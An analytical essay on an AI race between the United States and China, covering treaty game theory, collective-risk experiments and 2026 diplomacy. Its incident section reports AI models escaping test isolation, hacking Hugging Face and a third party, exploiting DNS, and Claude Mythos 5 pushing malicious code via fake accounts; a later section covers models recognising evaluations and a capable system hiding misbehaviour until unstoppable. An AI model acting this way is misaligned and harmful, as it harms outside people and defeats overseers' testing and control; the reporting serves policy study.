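If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that finds a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. A team with a large lead can be more careful. Arms control inspections could therefore increase the risk if they show two governments that they are almost level. But the teams in this model can't agree to stop, so the result applies to exchanging information without also agreeing on limits.

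Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model rival states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. The state that is behind waits when hostility is moderate or when it has little chance of winning. When hostility is high and that state is fairly capable, it gambles on a dangerous version of the technology, though the risk falls if it catches up. If the model is right, American export controls that kept China slightly behind but still in contention could make a reckless Chinese project more likely.

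They also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose, because states that had been holding off on a powerful technology may decide to use it once it becomes somewhat safer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence directly. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and measure its cost as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Suppose two states are level and the winner takes everything. With fairly low uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

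- Below 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, it will agree to a mutual pause once the cost passes 0.4. Its rival will agree only once the cost reaches 2.8, because cutting corners improves the rival's chances more. Making victory less decisive lowers these thresholds.

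But the model has a serious weakness. When both states pause, one still wins the race safely, usually the leader. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to very careful development than to a halt. In a real halt, the leader would get nothing for being ahead, so it would probably be harder to persuade than in the model.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Volunteers in a game aren't governments, but the result agrees with two models built on quite different assumptions. An agreement may need to offer a lagging state something better than staying behind.

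### Joining and complying are separate decisions

A treaty can fail because an important state never joins, or because one joins and then cheats. Measures that prevent cheating can discourage joining.

Take the low-risk case, in which cheating on an agreement would raise a state's payoff from 60 to 80. Call this gain *G*. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*. A state they find guilty pays a penalty *F*. An honest member can therefore expect 60 − *fF* and a cheat 80 − *dF*. Honesty is at least as good if

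*F* ≥ *G*/(*d* − *f*)

Without a treaty, both states would race and get 10 each. Membership is therefore worth 50 to an honest state, minus what it expects to lose through false accusations. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Expected loss to an honest state | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
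| 50% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| 14% | 500 | 50 | 0 |

Better detection allows a smaller penalty, which makes the treaty safer for honest states to join. When detection is very poor, a penalty harsh enough to deter cheating also drives honest states away.

Inspectors can't get this benefit just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose reporting every odd reading raises detection from 50% to 90% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 40%. The penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 50 to 40, but an honest state's expected loss rises from 5 to 16. This is a real danger with AI, because a data centre may have innocent reasons for an unexplained burst of activity.

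Between the United States and China, the penalty would probably be a return to racing, which would leave each with 10. An honest state then expects 60 − 50*f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate, and a cheat expects 80 − 70*d*, where *d* is the detection rate. If the false alarm rate is 10%, a detection rate of about 36% is enough to make complying the better choice. This is encouraging, but it assumes that inspectors catch the cheat before it builds a lead.

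In the high-risk case, neither state needs a penalty to make it comply. Each only needs to know that the other is complying, because cheating would then lower its own payoff from 60 to 20.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asks which agreements could last anyway. Each member must prefer staying to leaving, and any threat to punish a member must be one the others would want to carry out.

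A small example shows how hard it is to make joining and complying worthwhile for every country. Suppose that when a country holds back, it loses 10 and every country, including itself, gains 4. No country would hold back alone. If three do it together, each gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. None of them wants to leave, because the other two would then gain only 8 each and would stop holding back as well. If a fourth country joined, all four would have a net gain of 6. But the fourth country gains 12 by staying outside, so it does not join.

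The agreement therefore stops growing at three members, no matter how many countries would benefit. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), Barrett proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, but that "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

AI differs from pollution in ways that make cooperation easier in some respects and harder in others. Only a few countries could build superintelligence soon, so the essential agreement might need just two members at first. But all the capable states would have to take part, because one successful project could undo everyone else's restraint, whereas each country's pollution cuts help a little even if others do nothing. Free-riding is less attractive when it means racing, because the state that leaves would be creating the danger it wanted others to prevent.

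In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett says a climate treaty must attract enough countries, make them comply and require substantial action from them, all at the same time. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol failed at all three. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but was about 30% above that target by 2005. Russia joined with a limit so high that it had emission allowances to sell. Even if every country had taken part and complied, global emissions would have kept rising.

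After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms before they would ratify it, and negotiators kept them in by weakening the requirements. An AI treaty could be weakened in the same way, with limits set so high that no important developer would have to change its plans.

Barrett's example of success is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO judges ruled against it. The rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, so it drew up tariffs on products such as oranges from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, just before the European tariffs were due. He never considered leaving the WTO, because the United States would have lost its membership access to foreign markets.

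### Chips, trade and shared benefits

The Montreal Protocol allowed only its members to trade with each other in the restricted chemicals and goods that contained them. An AI treaty would need a similar benefit that only members can have. The obvious candidate is access to advanced chips, as in Belfield's proposal.

Whether a country gains by joining depends heavily on how much of the world's advanced chip supply the treaty's members make. Suppose a country would lose 6 by accepting the treaty's limits and 10 by losing all access to advanced chips. If members make a share *m* of the world's supply and sell only to one another, the country loses 10*m* by staying outside, so it joins once *m* is above 60%. If it makes chips itself, its joining raises *m* and may lead the next country to join too.

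At present, a treaty that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other main chip suppliers would start well above any such level. It would lose this advantage if China or another non-member learned to make comparable chips in large numbers. A treaty that also banned members from buying chips would have less to offer them, so this incentive to join is weakest in the strictest treaties.

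Barrett warns that very strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that impose them lose trade too, so they may not follow through. He would split the climate problem into separate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it, because a single treaty covering everything can be enforced only as well as the part that is hardest to enforce. This counts against the MIRI draft, since trade restrictions could help enforce its limits on chips but not its ban on research. Countries can't withhold ideas that others have already published.

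Leading states can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both states do better under it. When being first is very valuable, though, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this kind, in which the leaders share civilian nuclear technology.

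### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022, Hoffman and colleagues published a large synthesis of research on this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One of them told Nautilus, in *Do international treaties work?*, that they had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 reported results in enough detail for the team to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

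They concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for trade and finance treaties, which consistently worked. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and habits fairly early, more than through slow legal processes.

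The results fit Barrett's theory well. Trade treaties give governments benefits that they want and can easily withhold from a member that cheats. Human rights treaties give them much less to gain or withhold, since one government benefits little when another treats its citizens better.

The findings are less useful for predicting how well a particular AI treaty would work. They average over agreements with very different purposes, and researchers can't observe what the same governments would have done without those agreements. An arms control treaty may also succeed by preventing a rare disaster, which is hard to measure. Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty without inspections or penalties would change what states do.

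### What the United States, China and everyone else would gain

The economic stakes are very large. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, roughly a sixth to a quarter of world output at the time. The estimate predates most of the recent progress in AI, and such forecasts are uncertain anyway.

The figure covers AI of all kinds, however, and a treaty against superintelligence wouldn't give all of it up, because companies would take years to work out everything that existing models are good for. In the game, this value belongs in *R*. The more of it a treaty preserves, the smaller the risk that justifies signing:

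| Value of mutual restraint (*R*) | Risk above which racing alone stops paying |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20% |
| 60 | 10% |
| 80 | 5% |

A treaty's exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars therefore make cheating less tempting, as well as making the treaty more popular. Supervised development would probably preserve more of AI's value than the MIRI draft would, but it would also leave more of the danger in place.

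**The United States** has the most to give up if its lead is real. A halt would turn an expected victory into a draw, and a president would have to defend that choice at the next election. Roussel and colleagues point out that such domestic contests can override the national interest. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They believe governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, but most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024. If American officials think the risk is only a few per cent and expect to win, they are in the low-risk case, and a treaty would have to offer them something besides safety.

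States could gain security against a Chinese project they can't see. They could also gain protection from the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe, although a government is unlikely to see itself as the threat.

**China** has less to lose from a halt but would be cautious about a treaty that fixed its position as the runner-up, much as the Soviet Union was about a missile freeze in 1964. In the models, it is also the state most tempted to cut corners. Its companies are investing heavily. Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba's announced plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Belfield would offer China access to chips, which might persuade it to accept limits anyway, but Washington would first need monitoring good enough to show that the chips weren't going into a secret project.

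**States without frontier developers** can't win the race but would suffer in a catastrophe. In the low-risk case, each of these states has an expected loss of 40 if the two leaders race. These states should want the United States and China to reach an agreement, and they would benefit from it whether or not they joined.

Small countries might not join, because they could stay outside, enjoy the safety the treaty provides and earn money by hosting data centres for companies that wanted to avoid inspection. The treaty therefore has to offer them something they would lose by staying out, and access to chips is probably the most valuable thing available. Countries that supply the chips or the machines to make them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, are in a much stronger position and could reasonably ask for a say in the terms, because Washington and Beijing would need their cooperation to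 track new hardware.

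## Does uncertainty about the danger prevent cooperation?

In the two-state game, each government has a definite estimate of the risk of catastrophe. No real government has one for superintelligence, and a sceptic could argue that nobody gives up something valuable to avoid such a vague danger. Laboratory experiments, most of them designed with climate change in mind, offer some evidence on this. Their results depend heavily on which part of the danger people are unsure about.

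### When everyone knows the odds

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for climate protection. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability the researchers had announced beforehand. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

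| Risk of losing everything if the group missed its target | Average amount collected | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €73 | None |

A player's fair share of the target was €20, which left €20 to take home. Someone who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50%, and €4 when it was 90%. Groups facing a 10% risk therefore had good reason to ignore the target. At 90%, players could expect to keep far more by reaching it, but half of the groups still fell short. Many groups missed narrowly, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls the worst outcome, since players pay for protection and don't get it.

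So even a nearly certain, undisputed danger doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each player also has to trust the others to contribute.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) separated uncertainty about the size of a loss from uncertainty about what triggers it. In its experiment, groups had ten players, and each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group 5 cents. Each player also had a separate fund of €20 and lost €15 of it if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

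Some groups knew all these numbers. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

The arithmetic explains the difference. An equal share of 150 chips is 15 chips, which costs a player €6. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than that, so a player who expects the others to pay should pay too. With an uncertain threshold, no single chip is likely to be the decisive one. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/*w*. Including the 5 cents, it is worth this much to the player who contributes it:

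€15/*w* + €0.05

The table compares that with the chip's value to all ten players. Each extra chip costs €1.

| Width of the range | Value to the contributor | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 chips | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 20 chips | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 100 chips | €0.20 | €2.00 |

The extra chip benefits the group at every width in the table, but it benefits the contributor only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. When the range is wider than that, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

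Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line and found that it did. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Better science can therefore narrow the range without changing behaviour. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 raises the contributor's return from 20 cents to 35, which is still far below the cost.

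### Replications and contrary results

In several other experiments, groups cooperated well when they knew where the threshold was and badly when they didn't. But *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and concludes that even an uncertain threshold is better for cooperation than none. People contribute more when they fear a sudden catastrophe at an unknown point than when they expect only gradual damage.

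Researchers disagree more about the effect of uncertain losses. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that uncertainty about impact also makes groups less successful. In the paper's own experiment, players did not know how many rounds they had to reach the target. They gave more at the start and tended to match what others had given, though groups seemed to succeed less often when the deadline was very uncertain.

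Communication can help too. In the game described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt and what they expected did better. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players were less inclined to give up when their group fell behind. Inequality also complicates cooperation. In a rerun of Milinski's 90% game, reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, some groups started with unequal amounts of money, and the poorer players gave a larger share of what they had.

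Theoretical work suggests that Barrett and Dannenberg's result depends on how the danger grows. In *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) show that whether cooperation is feasible depends strongly on how risk changes with total contributions. In the simulations in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, losses could occur repeatedly and at unpredictable times, and players did best by contributing early even when the losses weren't catastrophic. If AI causes a series of moderate disasters, governments may therefore have more reason to act early than the threshold experiments imply.

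### How much can a game with chips reveal about states?

The players stood to lose tens of euros at most, and some may have contributed because they cared about the climate. (In Milinski's game, the money in a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate protection.) They also couldn't use force against each other. A player who contributed more than the others ended up a little poorer, whereas a government that stops developing AI might be unable to defend itself against one that didn't. This probably makes cooperation between states harder than the experiments suggest.

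On the other hand, Barrett and Dannenberg's players could only make pledges, while states can also inspect each other, negotiate for years, and punish a country that breaks its word.

The players also believed what the experimenter told them, so even when they didn't know where the threshold was, they knew that it existed and that crossing it would cost them money. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence poses a danger at all.

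### What kind of uncertainty does AI present?

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%. Among other respondents, who were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, the median was 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the numbers are a rough guide to opinion at best. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI.

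Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. The experts tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control or to expect it to become an agent that people can't control. Those who were least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

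An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that hearing the arguments is not enough to persuade sceptics of the danger. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 forecasters and experts who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and they discussed the risk for eight weeks. Neither group changed its view much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

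Governments may be just as hard to persuade. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump thought fears about AI were overblown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Ordinary people are more worried about AI than experts are in some respects. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. More than half of each group worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating it. That gives politicians a reason to act. But people worry about their jobs and false information as well as catastrophe, and negotiators can't tell from public concern where to set a limit.

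AI therefore combines every kind of uncertainty tested in the experiments with doubt about whether the danger is real. Barrett and Dannenberg's result about uncertain losses offers only a little reassurance about AI, because even the smallest possible loss in their game was worth avoiding. A government that puts the risk near zero is closer to the players in Milinski's experiment who faced a 10% risk of loss and had little reason to contribute.

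Uncertainty about the threshold matters even among those who accept the danger. Proposed limits on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each of two states 400, as in the earlier game, and that doubling its largest training run would be worth 30 to a state. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next *w* doublings, one more doubling has these effects:

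| Doublings in the range (*w*) | Added risk | Expected cost to the state that goes ahead | Expected cost to both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 10 | 20 |

With a range of 10 doublings, the state stops out of self-interest. With a range of 20, it goes ahead even though the two states together lose by it. With a range of 40, the doubling is worth the risk even when both states' losses count. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out what the other state loses by falling behind, but it shows one reason cooperation may be easier on AI than on climate change. If only two states matter, each takes account of half the damage, rather than the tenth it would consider if there were ten players.

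Governments could also create their own threshold by agreeing on a limit and making clear that crossing it would end the agreement. Each would then know exactly which act would bring the loss, as the players did when the threshold was 150 chips. The limit could be set anywhere short of the point at which AI actually becomes dangerous. However, the other governments would have to be able to see a breach, and all would have to care enough about the danger to agree on a limit in the first place.

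### Disasters as triggers of policy

An accident might persuade governments where arguments haven't. Political scientists call this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. Such an event gets an issue onto the agenda, but whether a law follows depends a lot on whether an organised group is ready to use the event to argue for one.

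International rules can follow a disaster quickly. In January 1914, less than two years after the *Titanic* sank, governments signed a convention on lifeboats, radio watches and ice patrols, though the First World War kept it from coming into force.

Chernobyl, the comparison Stuart Russell used for AI, was a very visible disaster. It led to faster but narrower agreements, mainly on reporting future accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September, governments had adopted one convention requiring states to report such accidents promptly and another on helping each other deal with them. Neither convention limited what reactors a country could build or how it ran them. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing each other's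 reports and has no penalties.

Near misses are less reliable warnings. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses took more risks than people who didn't. They seemed to treat an escape as evidence of safety, even when it was luck.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Most AI incidents in 2026 were closer to a near miss than to Chernobyl. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models it was testing for hacking skills had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) described in October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This attempted supply-chain attack, a type of attack that reaches victims through software they already trust, caused no real-world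 harm.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a test with reduced safeguards. They compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a third party after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. By then, American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

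OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Condon says this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

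The pause is evidence that a leading company will briefly stop its most important work even when no one has been hurt. But it lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when its new precautions were good enough. It also did little to change American policy on the race. Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot".

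The incidents were also ambiguous. They showed that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions and can break into well-defended systems, but not how much more capable a model would have to be before nobody could stop it. That kind of uncertainty did the most damage to cooperation in the experiments. And a model that can hack a technology company is alarming to a safety researcher but may look useful to a defence ministry. In response to the Hugging Face incident and others like it, OpenAI's policy paper supports pacing frontier development through collective action and international collaboration, but also wants to give advanced AI to people who defend computer systems.

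### Models that suspect a test

Governments could look for danger in controlled tests instead of waiting for accidents, but that works only if a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

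A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure whether such suspicion affects behaviour by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of its automated audits. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

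Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety. Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models that Anthropic and AISI examined after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

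Bad behaviour also becomes easier to dismiss. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. A developer could say that such a model would never attack anyone it believed to be real. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

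That is sensible advice for a testing institute, but it may not convince a government that wants to keep building. An official who doubts the danger can blame an alarming result on an artificial test and accept a reassuring one at face value. A worried official can do the reverse. If the United States and China run separate tests, they could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

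### Would a serious incident bring agreement?

People who expect a disaster to produce a treaty can point to Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, which were both followed by agreements within a year. An AI incident that killed people in several countries would be much harder to explain away than the events of 2026. It might also reduce disagreement between governments about the danger, which can start a race even when only one government has doubts.

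The opposite view is that an incident would speed up the race. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb. If an AI system crippled a power grid, armed forces everywhere would want to know how. An incident that hurt only one of the two leading countries might also give the other a chance to get ahead, especially if the victim slowed down. An attack that one government ordered would be a reason to arm, whereas a system that had clearly escaped its makers' control would be a better argument for shared limits. Investigators might take months to establish which had happened.

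A warning could also come too late. If a moderately capable system fails conspicuously, people have time to respond. But a system capable enough to take control would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. If it did, the first undisputed harm might be the catastrophe. Nobody knows whether AI will cause smaller disasters first. The 2026 incidents make this more plausible, since the models involved made little effort to wait for a better opportunity. However, models that recognise tests may be better at hiding such failures.

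A serious accident would most likely bring quick agreement on reporting incidents and on some safety standards. Limits on development would be much harder to agree on, because governments would still have to decide what to limit, by how much and how to check compliance.

Preparing legislation before a disaster could make a large difference. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil spill laws for around 14 years. In August 1990 it passed one that required tankers using American ports to have double hulls by set dates. Shipowners everywhere wanted to keep using those ports, and in 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted similar requirements for the world's tankers. If a country that controls the supply of advanced chips had a bill ready when an AI disaster happened, it could likewise sell chips only to buyers who accepted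 its limits.

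## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026, governments had signed one treaty devoted to AI, which wasn't yet in force, and had made a growing number of unenforceable promises. No agreement between states limits how capable a model may become or how much computation anyone may use to train it. The strictest rules for developers are in domestic and European Union (EU) law.

### A treaty about human rights

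The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must assess the risks that AI systems pose to these, give people a way to complain about serious harm, and report to the other members on what they have done. They must also consider whether to ban some uses, but each government decides that for itself.

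In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. They include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member.

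Even in force, the convention would barely constrain the race for superintelligence. It excludes national defence, and members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development are exempt too, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Each member chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU says it will apply the convention's principles to them through its AI Act, and Norway will apply the same principles, but Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

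This treaty responded to real and familiar harms. In the Netherlands, for example, tax officials relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is already binding in all 27 EU countries, and foreign companies that sell there have to follow it. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and restricts how police use live facial recognition in public.

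The Act also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

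Training GPT-4 took about twice as much computation as the AI Act's threshold, so the Act would have required its developer to report and test it. The MIRI draft would have prohibited the model. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a model reaches the market.

No frontier model had caused a disaster when EU legislators settled these rules in December 2023, so the legislators were acting on a forecast. This counts against the sceptics' claim that governments fear only what they have seen. But most of the cost falls on American companies, because Europe has few developers near the frontier. European governments were less willing to accept binding rules when their own companies stood to lose. A month before the deal, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct.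 France and Germany then had high hopes for their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules on sensitive uses such as hiring.

### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to inform governments about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can give orders to a state or company.

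The United States still objected to the panel, which American officials called an overreach of the UN's mandate. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Since 2025, Washington has rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

If governments race partly because they disagree about the danger, a respected panel could still be useful. However, it can't make a company show it an unreleased model.

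In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of the signatories had seen AI cause such harm, and signing committed them to very little.

### The United States and China, May to September 2026

The Biden administration held one official meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

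President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the US-China agenda. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning official talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

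In September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would tell each other about AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent explained that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" should be less opaque to each other, as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

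Trump did not expect to go further. On the morning of 24 September, he said of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

Each government published a list of results. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded an agreement to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

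The American version was almost identical, but it called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the agreed wording doesn't single out superintelligence in the stricter sense.

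CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent explained the next step in a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The exchange on testing would be the most useful part for anyone who wants a treaty, since governments that can't agree on how to test a model will struggle to agree on which models are dangerous.

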